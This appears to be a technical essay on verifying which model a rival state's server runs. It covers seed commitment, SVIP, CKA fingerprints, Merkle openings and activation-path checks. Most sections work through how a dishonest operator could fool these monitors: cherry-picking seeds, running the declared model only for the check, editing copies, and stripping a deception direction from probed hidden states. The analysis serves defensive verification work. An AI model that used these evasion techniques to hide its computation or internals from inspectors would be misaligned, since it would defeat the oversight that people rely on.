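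They present this as a defence against a worker who has a small model write the answer and the large model read it. They argue that unless the small model happens to write exactly what the large one would have, the words will fail to match at several checked positions "with overwhelming probability". A scheduler also passes each word back into the model and signs the record, so a worker can't swap in a different text afterwards. In their tests, the system detected forged outputs more than 99.8% of the time.

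The argument has several gaps when the rival is a nation-state. The rule as written applies only to the last token, so the rival could have the concealed model write everything before it and let the declared model choose only that token. The verifier has already recomputed the states at every position, so checking all of them would take little extra computation.

The probability also depends on how often the two models choose the same word. If they agree at 80% of positions, twenty random checks will all pass about 1% of the time, since 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01. If the concealed model is a light edit of the declared one and agrees at 99% of positions, all twenty checks will pass about 82% of the time.

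The rule also assumes greedy decoding. An honest server that samples with noise will often output a word that doesn't have the highest logit. Wang and colleagues mention deterministic reseeding as the solution when they discuss a different attack. With a shared seed, their check becomes much like Token-DiFR.

The signed record doesn't help much here. In VeriLLM the scheduler is a separate participant, but the rival would run the whole server. Even if the inspector received each word before the server produced the next, the concealed model could generate each word and the declared model could then process it.

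### Who chooses the seed

If the rival chooses the seed, it may not need to forge anything. Suppose the declared model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 20% of the time. The rival can try seeds until one gives a harmless answer, which takes 1.25 attempts on average, and then report that seed with the genuine text and hidden states, which pass every check.

The rival could also search for a seed with which the declared model would have produced a concealed model's text. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiments, the average surprisal was about 0.5 nats per token. At that rate, a 10-token text has a probability of about e⁻⁵, so the rival would have to try around 150 seeds. A 200-token text would take about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, which is too many to try. Text from another model will usually be even less likely under the declared model, and no seed will work if the text contains a token that the filters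 discard.

This protection fails if the rival can choose the noise separately at each position, because it can then make the sampler pick any word that passes the filter. All the noise therefore has to come from one seed by an agreed formula. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) makes each random value depend on the context as well as the position.

The inspector could instead choose a new seed for each request and send it with the prompt. If the rival learned the prompts and seeds in advance, it could run the declared model beforehand, see which answers would be incriminating, and arrange an outage for those requests. After any outage, the inspector should therefore repeat the request with the same prompt and seed.

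The rival also has reason to object to this arrangement, because an inspector with a trusted copy could privately try thousands of seeds, find one that makes the declared model give a very rare dangerous answer, and present that answer as typical.

If both sides contribute to the sampling seed, neither can choose it. The rival picks a random number and commits to it without revealing it. The inspector sends the prompt and a second random number, the rival reveals the first, and the seed is a hash of the two. The rival can work out the seed before it reveals its number, so the agreement should treat a refusal to reveal it as a failed inspection. Both sides also need a record of what they used. Rinberg and colleagues assume a tamper-evident log of every input, output and seed. In *EigenAI*, the operator puts the seed and sampling rules in a receipt. Two governments could each keep a signed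 copy of the record.

The inspector could avoid dealing with seeds by working only at temperature zero, which needs no random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to audit five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Three scored well above the honest reference, but at least two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. Temperature zero has a greater drawback for a safety inspection: it gives only one answer per prompt, so a dangerous plan that appears in one sampled answer out of twenty may never appear.

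## Statistical fingerprints of hidden states

An inspector who checks hidden states against a trusted copy of the model has to run the copy on every new text. A rival might allow this for a few days in a guarded cluster and then insist on wiping the machines. During those days, the inspector would want to record something that identifies the model's hidden states later.

A useful fingerprint has to depend on the prompt as well as the model. A classifier that only distinguishes the declared model's states from those of other models can be fooled. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *SVIP* that a dishonest provider can save genuine states from an old prompt and send them with every answer. The classifier accepts them because they come from the declared model.

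### SVIP's proxy task

Sun and colleagues designed SVIP for marketplaces where people rent out spare computing power. A platform with access to the open weights trains the check once, and customers then use it to test providers.

The check tests whether the hidden states contain certain information about the prompt, which Sun and colleagues call a proxy task. In the simplest version, the information is a list of the words that appear in the prompt. If the vocabulary is a, b, c and d, the prompt "abcc" has the label (1, 1, 1, 0). The customer can work out this label without running the model. The check has three steps:

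1. The provider runs the model on the prompt and takes the last-layer states of the prompt's tokens.
2. A small network, the feature extractor, compresses them into one vector of 1,024 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes. The provider returns this vector with the answer.
3. The customer feeds the vector into a second network, which predicts the label, and compares the prediction with the true label.

The platform trains both networks only on the declared model's states. Other models represent the words of the prompt differently, so the networks should predict badly from those models' states.

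This version is easy to fool. A provider who has the second network can work out the label, start with random numbers and adjust them until the network predicts that label, without ever running a language model. Sun and colleagues tried this on 10,000 prompts with Llama-2-13B as the declared model. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the network predicted exactly the right label from the invented vectors 99.90% of the time.

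### Adding a secret

The full protocol gives the customer a secret string of 48 bits. A third network turns the prompt and the secret into a label of 128 numbers, so the provider can't work out the label from the prompt alone. The provider receives only an encoded form of the secret, which it joins to the hidden states before compressing them into a vector. The customer accepts the vector if the predicted label is close enough to the true one. Sun and colleagues set the permitted distance so that about 95% of honest vectors pass.

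A provider can still collect examples and use them to train an adapter, a small network that turns a cheaper model's states into imitations of the declared model's. When Sun and colleagues tested this for Llama-2-13B, fewer than half of the imitations passed as long as the adapter had been trained on no more than 400 prompts under one secret. For Llama-3.1-70B, the limit was 600 to 800 prompts. The protocol therefore changes the secret every 400 to 600 prompts.

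Providers can also pose as customers to collect secrets and their encoded forms, then train a network to reverse the encoding. This network recovered no new secrets after training on 10,000 pairs, but recovered 60–92% after training on a million. Ong and colleagues object that SVIP's security depends on a trusted third party to retrain the networks and on providers never learning a customer's secret.

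An inspector who receives full hidden states can avoid the second attack by running the feature extractor on their own machines, because the rival then never needs the encoded secret.

However, the secret only stops a provider who wants to avoid running the declared model. A rival state can run the declared model on the prompt, return the genuine vector, and use a concealed model to write the answer. The rival will pass SVIP's check, which uses only the hidden states for the prompt. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) reports a test of a similar scheme in which all 11 dishonest providers escaped detection by running the real model just for the check.

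### SVIP's error rates

Sun and colleagues treat "the provider used the declared model" as the positive result, so their false negatives are false alarms and their false positives are missed detections. They tested each declared model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, pairing each prompt with 30 secrets. The rates below are for a single prompt.

| Declared model | False alarms | Missed detections, six smaller models | Missed detections, random states |
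|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.41% | 1.75–2.44% | 1.97% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-30B | 3.42% | 0.33–0.83% | 0.05% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% | 0.00–0.01% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.13% | 0.81–2.07% | 0.26% |

These rates are far better than those Sun and colleagues got from the text alone. When they trained a classifier to tell Llama-2-13B's answers from those of the six smaller models, it had a false-alarm rate of 36% and missed 59% of the substitutions.

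The false-alarm rate rises on unfamiliar prompts. On a set of toxic prompts, which may be closer to what an inspector would ask, it reached 15% for GPT-NeoX-20B and 9% for Llama-3.1-70B. On a set of short factual questions, it reached 16% for Falcon-40B. When Sun and colleagues trained and tested the networks on mathematics or programming problems, false alarms stayed below 2.3%, so training on text similar to the test prompts should help. An inspector should therefore include many sensitive subjects in the training prompts.

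The missed-detection rates are less informative about a rival state, because the substitutes were easy to catch. They had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while the declared models had 13 to 70 billion. Their hidden states were also too short for the feature extractor, so Sun and colleagues multiplied them by a random matrix to get the right length. This mixes up their values and makes them look even less like the declared model's. When Llama-2-13B was the declared model, the substitutes passed about as often as random numbers did.

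Sun and colleagues report no tests on substitutes of the same shape, quantized copies or fine-tuned copies. An edited copy would probably pass most of the time, since its states have the right length and nearly the right values. SVIP's tolerance is also much wider than that of a comparison with a trusted copy, because it has to allow for all the errors SVIP's networks make on honest states, not just numerical noise.

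SVIP also can't detect a change to the reported layer-15 states, because it uses only the last layer.

### Combining 30 queries

A false-alarm rate of 3% per prompt would be far too high for an agreement between governments, so Sun and colleagues combine the results of many prompts. They declare the provider honest if at least a share τ of B prompts pass. If an honest provider passes each prompt with probability p₁ and a dishonest one with probability p₀, they prove that

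P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2B(p₁ − τ)²),

P(missed detection) ≤ exp(−2B(τ − p₀)²).

When Llama-2-7B replaces Llama-3.1-70B, p₁ is 96.87% and p₀ is 0.81%. With 30 prompts and τ = 0.5, the first limit is about two in a million and the second about one in two million. Sun and colleagues also use a normal approximation to get a much smaller false-alarm rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, but this approximation is unreliable for such rare events. The exact binomial formula gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

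All these figures assume that the 30 results are independent. If they are, an honest provider would fail the combined test only about three times in a million, even with a false-alarm rate of 16% per prompt. But an honest provider's failures can share a cause, as they can in checks against a trusted copy. For example, a prompt template missing from the networks' training data could make almost every prompt fail.

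The second limit also assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on every prompt. Suppose a rival cheats on 12 of the 30 prompts and answers the other 18 honestly. It needs 15 passes, and the honest answers alone will provide them more than 99% of the time.

The inspector could investigate each failure separately, but most failures would be false alarms. If a rival falsifies one prompt in 10,000, the chance that a given failed prompt is a falsified one is

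(0.0001 × 0.9919) / (0.0001 × 0.9919 + 0.9999 × 0.0313) ≈ 0.3%.

Sun and colleagues propose a statistical method for identifying which prompts received falsified results from a provider that cheats only occasionally. The method assumes that the provider switches models at random with a fixed probability, whereas a state would choose which prompts to target by subject.

### REEF and centred kernel alignment

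Another group of methods comes from disputes over stolen models. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a developer secretly built a model on someone else's. It compares the two models' hidden states using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

The two models may have states of different lengths, so CKA doesn't compare the states directly. It compares how each model arranges the same set of prompts:

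1. Run both models on the same prompts and take one hidden state per prompt from each.
2. For each model, subtract its average state from all its states.
3. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of states. Call the tables K and L.
4. Compute

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all the entries of a table.

As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

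Suppose a model gives three prompts the centred states in the second column below. The other columns show two altered versions of those states.

| Prompt | Original | Numbers rotated | Second number deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| C | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| CKA with the original | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Rotating the states leaves their dot products unchanged, so their CKA with the originals is exactly 1. Multiplying every state by the same constant doesn't change it either. This makes CKA useful to an owner who suspects that a thief has shuffled a stolen model's internal numbers, but an inspector whose probe reads one fixed direction needs to detect rotation, because it would make the probe's readings meaningless.

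In the last column, the rival has deleted one of only two directions, and the CKA is still 0.95. In a real model, one direction matters much less. Suppose the states vary equally and independently along 100 directions, each of which adds 1 to the sum of squares. If the rival deletes one direction from the states it reports, then

CKA = 99 / √(100 × 99) = √0.99 ≈ 0.995.

A CKA of 0.995 looks like a nearly perfect match, even though a probe for the deleted direction would read zero on every prompt. The directions in real states vary in strength, and deleting a weak one would lower the CKA even less.

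Zhang and colleagues used 200 questions from TruthfulQA and took the states from layer 18 in most of their experiments. They compared Llama-2-7B with several fine-tuned versions and a 4-bit copy, among other models. Derived models like these scored an average of 0.96 over all pairs of layers, and unrelated models scored 0.24. A version that its developers had trained on another 700 billion tokens still scored 0.9962, so an edited copy would look almost the same as the declared model.

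### Unrelated models can also score high

Later experiments found a much smaller gap between related and unrelated models. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used REEF's settings to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs averaged 0.718, but the two ranges overlapped.

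Part of the problem is the small number of prompts. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors, each with 8,192 numbers, and got a CKA of 0.976. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles, so both similarity tables look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal reduced the score to 0.001.

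The correction didn't separate related from unrelated pairs of real models, however. Related pairs then averaged 0.801 and unrelated ones 0.646, but the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. Tang and colleagues think that models trained on similar data come to represent text in similar ways. When they replaced all the weights with random numbers, corrected scores averaged only 0.46, which supports this explanation.

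REEF may still be useful for choosing among candidates. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 21. But if an inspector has only a score of 0.75 between the reported states and the declared model's, it's hard to tell whether the two models are even related.

Tang and colleagues propose a different fingerprint, which records how much each layer changes the state, how these changes vary across layers, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. In their tests, it separated model families better than several earlier methods and survived fine-tuning, quantization and pruning (removing weights). This robustness helps an owner trace a stolen model, but an inspector looking for edited copies needs a fingerprint that such edits would break.

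### Descent and integrity

REEF and Tang's method use fingerprints that survive fine-tuning to test for descent, meaning whether one model came from another. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR are meant to test for integrity, meaning whether the model is unchanged. That requires a fingerprint that breaks under fine-tuning, but neither method has a published result on fine-tuned copies. SVIP is meant to identify the exact model, but it hasn't been tested on edited copies, so nobody knows how small a change it can detect.

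The two kinds of fingerprint also usually face different attacks. A thief wants a stolen model to look unrelated to the original, while a rival wants its states to look like the declared model's. *SELF* (2025), which takes fingerprints from the weights, considers both attacks. In the second, an attacker fine-tunes a model until its fingerprint resembles an unrelated model's. In attacks on Llama2-7B, the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. But a rival that controls the server doesn't need to disguise a model's weights, since it can run the declared model and alter only the states it sends.

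The kind of fingerprint an inspector needs depends on the falsification:

| Falsification | Fingerprint needed |
|---|---|
| Substituted model | Descent may be enough for an unrelated model; a close relative, such as an earlier release, requires integrity |
| Edited copy | Integrity, because a descent fingerprint would match |
| Fabricated states | Integrity, tested on each prompt and at each layer the probes read |
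| Split serving | Integrity, but taken from the public service, which usually returns only text |
| Declared decoy | Neither, because the decoy really is the declared model |

Prompts whose outputs change sharply after small edits to the model would make an integrity test more sensitive. One method that Hoque and colleagues examined looks for inputs on which the original model and a set of tampered copies disagree most. They also name two methods, ESF and RESF, that extend sensitive fingerprints to language models. The risk that a provider will recognize such inputs matters less on the inspection interface, because the rival already knows that every prompt there is a test.

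With a few days' access to a trusted copy, an inspector could make a simple integrity fingerprint without training any networks. The inspector would run the copy on several thousand secret prompts, record the hidden states, and later send each prompt to the rival's server once. Any edit that changes the states by more than numerical noise would then show up at every recorded layer.

The rival might object to how much data the inspector would take away. For Llama 3.1 8B, the states from all 32 layers for 10,000 prompts of 48 tokens would fill about 126 gigabytes. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, so the inspector could hide a full copy of them in the recording. Random projections would also help by shrinking the recording. At 32 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's fingerprints for all 10,000 prompts would take up about 31 megabytes. As with Activation-DiFR, the inspector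 would have to keep the projection matrix secret.

Once the inspector has used all the prompts, the two sides would have to set up the trusted copy again. The recording also can't cover answers the server hasn't written yet, so a concealed model could still write them.

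## Committing to weights and states before the questions are known

The inspector can make the rival commit to its weights before the inspection, and to each new answer's hidden states before the rival learns which states the inspector will check. A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. The rival later opens the commitment by disclosing part of the data and proving that this part matches what it committed to.

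### What a weight hash shows

A weight hash is the digest that a hash function computes from a model's weight file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte digests, and nobody has found two different files that share one.

If the weight file in the trusted cluster has the same hash that the rival published, it is identical to the file the rival hashed. The hash does not show which file the server loaded. The rival could publish the hash of the genuine file, leave that file on a disk, and start the server with a fine-tuned copy. It could also declare a decoy model and publish the decoy's hash, which would match just as well.

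Two files can hold the same model and still have different hashes. Splitting the file in four, storing the matrices in another order or adding a line of description changes the hash. So does converting the weights from a 16-bit to a 32-bit format, even though every number keeps its exact value. A 4-bit copy also has a different hash, but there the model itself has changed. A mismatch therefore shows that the files differ, but not whether the difference matters.

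The agreement would have to specify one file layout for hashing. Serving software often rearranges weights as it loads them, for instance by joining matrices or splitting them across chips, so a hash of the chips' memory would not match the hash of the file.

### Merkle trees and openings

The inspector needs the whole file to check an ordinary hash. A Merkle tree hashes data so that the rival can later disclose one piece and prove that it belongs to the original.

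Suppose the rival wants to commit to four hidden states, s₁ to s₄. It hashes each of them to get h₁ to h₄, the leaves of the tree. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).

Finally, it hashes those two together to get the root, H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and sends only the root to the inspector.

If the inspector asks for the third state, the server sends s₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The inspector hashes s₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches the earlier root, s₃ is the state the rival committed to, because a different state would give a different root.

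Openings stay small because each doubling of the data adds only one hash to an opening. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B has 32,000 hidden states across the 32 layers. The tree over these states has 15 levels, so an opening needs 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, plus 8,192 bytes for the state.

The same method works for weights. The rival can use a Merkle root over all the weight matrices as the weight hash and later open a few rows without revealing the rest.

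An inspector who receives every hidden state along with the answer needs only a signed record of them, not a tree, because the rival can't change the states after sending them. A tree is useful when the rival refuses to release all the states or when there are too many to send.

### Why the commitment has to come first

If the inspector names the positions before the rival sends the root, the rival can falsify all the others. For example, if the inspector announces a check of layer 15 at the 40th token, the rival can compute that state honestly, invent the rest, build a tree from the mixture and open the 40th token correctly. If the rival has to send the root first, it must decide what to falsify before it knows where the inspector will look. The inspector should then choose the positions at random so that the rival can't predict them.

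The commitment also needs to cover the prompt and answer. Otherwise the rival could commit to states from a harmless conversation and present them as belonging to this one. In Liu's proposed protocol, each leaf therefore includes the position and hashes of the prompt and answer. Liu acknowledges that this doesn't prove the server computed the states from that text, only that the rival claimed so before the check.

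Committing first would also solve a problem with random projections. A rival who knows the projection matrix can alter a state without changing its fingerprint. The rival could commit to the full states, then receive the seed for the matrix and return a fingerprint of every state. The inspector would open a few randomly chosen states in full to check that they match their fingerprints.

The rival needs to commit to its weights before anything else. If it could declare them after seeing the questions, it could fine-tune the model to give harmless answers and declare the fine-tuned weights. A trusted copy of those weights would then match the server's results on everything. Even with an early commitment, the rival can prepare for subjects it expects the inspector to raise.

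### How many positions to open

If a share f of the committed positions is false and the inspector opens k at random, the chance of opening at least one false position is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

For f = 1%, the chance that k openings miss every false position is 0.99ᵏ. This first drops below 1% at k = 459, so 459 openings are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

| False positions | Openings for a 99% chance |
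|---|---|
| One layer in 32, at every token | 146 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

A rival who removes the deception direction from layer 15 throughout an answer falls in the first row. A more careful rival might alter that layer only at the token where the probe would react. In a 500-token answer, that is one state in 16,000, so the inspector would do better to ask for all of layer 15, which is about four megabytes.

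This calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes every false position it opens. If a check catches only half of them, the effective share of false positions halves, and the inspector needs 919 openings instead of 459. The inspector also needs something to compare each opened state with, because a false state opens just as validly as a true one.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. To keep the chance of accusing an honest rival at 1% over 459 openings, the false-alarm rate per opening must be about one in 46,000.

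### Committed sparse-autoencoder traces

Liu uses a sparse autoencoder to decide whether an opened state came from the declared model. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use these features to study what a model represents. One autoencoder in Liu's experiments has 131,072 features.

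At each token, the server runs the autoencoder on the state from one agreed layer, keeps the 32 strongest features and their values, and puts them in a leaf of the tree. The verifier scores the opened leaves against a public library of 96 probe prompts, which cover tasks such as grammar, arithmetic and recalling facts. For each prompt, the library holds the average value μ of the declared model's 32 strongest features and the size σ of each one's honest variation. The score for one prompt is the average of

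|reported value − μ| / σ

over its 32 features, and a missing feature counts as zero. The final score averages over the prompts.

For example, a library entry might have only two features, which average 8 and 3 and both vary by 0.5. Reported values of 8.3 and 2.8 differ from those averages by 0.6 and 0.4 times that variation, and the mean of the two gives a score of 0.5. A substitute that reports 4 for the first feature and lacks the second, which counts as 0, differs by 8 and 6 times the variation, for a score of 7.

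Liu tested 17 dishonest providers. Some ran a smaller model from the same family, and others ran a model from another family. They used a linear map to make the substitute's states resemble the declared model's. The most capable also trained the substitute to imitate those states. All 17 scored above the threshold. The next table shows the best result for a trained substitute against each declared model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large increase means the training damaged the substitute.

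| Declared model | Substitute | Score | Threshold | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 4.19 | 1.509 | 1.55 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | its instruction-tuned version | 105.9 | 1.09 | 436 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 43.7 | 1.09 | 30 times |

The attack on Qwen3-1.7B cost about 32 cents in computing time and came within a factor of three of passing. Liu excludes retraining the whole substitute, but a state could afford it. A state would probably start from the declared model and edit it lightly, which should keep most features close to their normal values. The nearest case in the experiments is the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which had gone through far more training than a narrow edit would need.

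Liu set the threshold using a small sample of honest runs. The first threshold, 1.13, was based on 64 runs, but 24 of the next 48, which used different random seeds, exceeded it. Liu then pooled all 112 runs and raised the threshold to their highest score, 1.509. If future honest runs resemble these, the false-alarm rate should be below 2.64%, with 95% confidence. The jump in scores between the two samples is a reason to doubt that they will, and even 2.64% is far too high when checking hundreds of openings.

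Liu's argument that forgery is infeasible also has a problem. A forger who never runs the declared model has to invent a list of 32 features. The 96 prompts have different features, and Liu calculates that on Qwen3-1.7B no single list can score below 44.24 against the whole library. But that limit would apply to an honest list too. Honest scores below 1.51 seem possible only if the verifier compares each library entry with the features for the same prompt, but then a forger could copy the right entry from the public library and score close to zero. Keeping the library secret would prevent this, and Liu suggests secret, rotating probes as a later improvement.

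For an inspector, the 32 features also leave out much of the state. If the feature that tracks deception is the 40th strongest, the rival can change it without affecting the leaf. A secret model would need its own autoencoder, and a rival who trained it could make sure that no feature tracked deception.

### Random paths from output to input

An inspector can instead check whether the committed numbers follow from one another. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the server commit to its trace, meaning every activation it computed while producing the answer. A separate commitment fixes the weights. In a simple network, the activation of neuron j depends on the neurons that feed into it:

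aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where the w are weights and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Say two neurons with values 2 and 3 feed into a third with weights 0.5 and 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The third neuron should then have the value 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. If the server committed to 5, it fails the check.

Checking one neuron at random doesn't work well. Anchuri and colleagues found that the activations of two different models typically diverge only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer will probably pass even if the output is wrong. A rival could also compute every layer honestly except the last and put the false output there. In a network of 32 equal layers, a random check would land in the last layer only one time in 32.

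Their test therefore follows a path through every layer:

1. The verifier picks a random output neuron. The server opens its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights between them.
2. The verifier recomputes the output neuron and compares.
3. It picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check one layer down.
4. At the bottom, it compares the opened inputs with the actual query.

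The last step is essential, because a genuine trace from a different prompt would pass every check above it.

Anchuri and colleagues first tested whether different models produce different activations. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They ran 3,522 pictures of dogs through both and followed 50 random paths for each picture. Both networks were good at recognizing dogs, but their activations differed on all 176,100 paths, and the average difference along each path was at least 0.070.

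They also compared Llama-2-7B with its fine-tuned chat version. The TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR experiments did not compare a model with its fine-tuned copy. The two sets of weights differed by about 5%. Over 25 short texts, the difference in activations rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. This is encouraging for an inspector looking for edited copies, but turning a base model into a chat model takes much more training than removing one ability.

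However, these figures don't measure what the path test checks. To get them, the researchers fed the substitute's activations into a layer of the declared model and compared the result with the true one. A verifier can't do that without running the declared model. The path test compares each reported value with the reported values below it. A trace can be consistent in this way and still be far from the true one.

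The path test also restarts from the reported values at each layer, so the effects of a small edit don't build up as they do when a trusted copy recomputes the whole answer. Rounding errors don't build up either, which allows a tighter tolerance, but a small edit could still change each neuron's value by less than rounding does.

### The forgeries they tried

Anchuri and colleagues also looked at rivals who make up a trace. They tried three methods:

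- Gradient descent adjusts the input to the declared model little by little until the model gives the output the forger wants. Across about 3.5 million paths on Llama-2-7B-chat, the forged activations always differed from the true ones by at least 0.373.
- Inverse transforms start from the desired output and work backwards, undoing one layer at a time. On a three-layer network that classifies irises, none of 120 attempts came within 0.0001 of the true values at every layer. At a tolerance of 0.1, 73% did.
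- The swap attack exchanges the scores of the most and least likely words, then adjusts early activations to produce the new scores. This came much closer on Llama-2-7B-chat, with a smallest difference of 0.031.

These results again give the distance from the true trace. For gradient descent, that distance (0.373) is misleading because it has little to do with why the forged trace would fail. That trace is a real run of the declared model on a different input, so it should pass every check until the verifier compares the input with the prompt.

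The experiments also don't include a rival who makes the smallest possible change. Anchuri and colleagues point out that if the rival falsifies one neuron in a layer of N, checking a single path detects it with probability at most 1/N. With 4,096 neurons, the inspector would need to check nearly 19,000 paths for a 99% chance of detection. The rival can also spread a change across many numbers. Removing one direction from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers moves each number by about a sixty-fourth of the size of the total change, which may be within the tolerance.

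Anchuri and colleagues therefore claim security mainly against a rival who runs another model and commits to that model's real trace. They leave security against arbitrary forgery as an open problem for language models. They also assume that the commitment to the weights is correct, but here the rival would make that commitment.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying a path took about 12 milliseconds. Producing a full cryptographic proof of the computation took 388 seconds.

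A second protocol from the same paper could help two governments settle a dispute when the trusted copy and the rival's server give different answers. Each side commits to its trace, and a referee finds the first activation on which the traces differ by repeatedly halving the search range. For a trace of 131 million numbers, this takes 27 rounds. The referee then recomputes that one activation, without running the model. The protocol works only if honest runs match exactly, since otherwise the first difference would usually be a rounding error.

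### TensorCommitments

Baser and colleagues replace the hashes of a Merkle tree with polynomials. In the simplest case, the polynomial has one variable. Suppose the server commits to the value 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2. The line f(x) = 1 + 2x passes through both points. The commitment is the value of f at a secret position τ, encrypted so that no one can learn τ.

To open position 1, the server divides f(x) − 3 by x − 1. The division comes out exactly, with quotient 2, because f(1) really is 3. The verifier checks that

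f(τ) − 3 = 2 × (τ − 1),

which it can do without decrypting anything. If τ is 5, both sides are 8. A false claim that the value is 4 would leave a remainder, so the server would have no valid quotient to send.

TensorCommitments fits a polynomial in several variables, such as one for the layer and one for the token, because this is much faster than using a single variable. For 4,096 values, going from one variable to two cut the fitting time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125.

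On Llama 2 13B, committing and proving with TensorCommitments added 98.6 milliseconds to an inference of about ten seconds, and the verifier needed 12 milliseconds and no graphics processor. Baser and colleagues report that it detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. The gap was widest when a provider approximated a block of the model instead of skipping it, because TensorCommitments recomputes values inside the block while TOPLOC checks only the last layer. They also report far faster verification than with Merkle trees, but their Merkle trees had 64 branches at every node. With about 17 million leaves, each opening of such a tree takes 252 hashes, whereas an ordinary two-branch tree would need 24.

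The secret position would be a problem between rival states. Anyone who knows that τ is 5 can prove the false value 4 by sending 7/4 as the quotient, because 11 − 4 = 7/4 × 4. Baser and colleagues rely on a trusted party to set up the scheme and keep τ hidden. Two governments would have to generate τ jointly so that neither learned it. A Merkle tree has longer proofs but needs no secret, so it is probably the better choice here.

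The way Baser and colleagues choose what to check would work with either kind of commitment. They rank layers by a statistic of the weights that predicts how strongly a disturbance in the layer affects the output, and spend most of the checks on the highest-ranked ones. A rival who knows the ranking could falsify only the other layers. To prevent this, the verifier sometimes picks layers at random, and chooses only after the server has committed. If the verifier selects a falsified layer with probability p, and a share ρ of its values is wrong, then k random checks in that layer detect the falsification with probability

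p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ).

With p = 50%, ρ = 1% and k = 459, the chance of catching the rival is 49.5%. More checks in the same layer can't raise it above 50%, but choosing layers again for each answer gives a 99% chance of catching a rival who falsifies that layer in seven answers.

An inspector has to check every layer from the prompt to layer 15, which the probes read, because the inconsistency could be at any of them. If the rival has falsified layer 14 as well, the reported layer 15 may follow from it perfectly, so checking layer 15 alone could miss the falsification.

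The verifier recomputes each selected value from the committed inputs and the published weights. This recomputation connects the states to a particular model. Baser and colleagues say that the commitment checks alone "do not establish provenance".

### A rival who pays the honest cost

Liu argues that a dishonest provider can either commit to the substitute's features and risk detection, or run the declared model alongside the substitute and commit to genuine features. On one graphics card, running both models took 97% as long as honest service with the commitment. Running both saves the provider almost no time, so it has little reason to cheat this way.

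This argument fails against a state, which can easily pay to run both models. Liu's protocol did catch the 11 attackers who had escaped an SVIP-style check by running the declared model, but they would have passed Liu's protocol too if the comparison had let them run the declared model there.

Anchuri and colleagues rely on a similar argument about penalties. A provider who gains G by cheating, gets caught with probability p and then pays a penalty F should stay honest if

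p × F > G.

Even a small detection probability p is enough to deter a company that saves a fraction of a cent per answer by cheating. The inspector can't count on a small p to deter a state, because the gain G might be the military value of a concealed ability, and the penalty F might be the collapse of an agreement the state no longer wants.

Committing to the states still limits what the rival can do by running the declared model in parallel. If the inspector checks the opened states against a trusted copy of the declared model, nearly all of them have to be genuine. The rival can get genuine states by generating the answer with the concealed model and then running the declared model on that answer, but a shared random seed can expose this. The rival can also use the concealed model for everyone except the inspector, and no commitment made on the inspection interface can reveal that.

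### What the openings give away

The rival agreed to inspection on condition that its model stay secret, but openings in clear text disclose parts of it. In Anchuri and colleagues' test, each path produces about 3.4 megabytes of data for Llama-2-7B, and roughly half of that is weights and their proofs.

A more reliable test reveals more of the model's weights. To check a neuron, the inspector has to see all the weights that feed into it. The chance of catching a single falsified neuron in a layer equals the share of the layer's neurons that the inspector checks, so a 99% chance of detection requires seeing about 99% of that layer's weights. If 1% of the neurons are falsified, 459 checks give the same chance of detection, but in a layer of 4,096 neurons they still reveal up to 11% of the weights. Repeated inspections would reveal more.

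The unopened parts can also leak. A 16-bit activation has only 65,536 possible values, so if each leaf held one activation, an inspector who received a neighbouring hash could try every value until one matched. Adding a long random number to each leaf before hashing prevents this.

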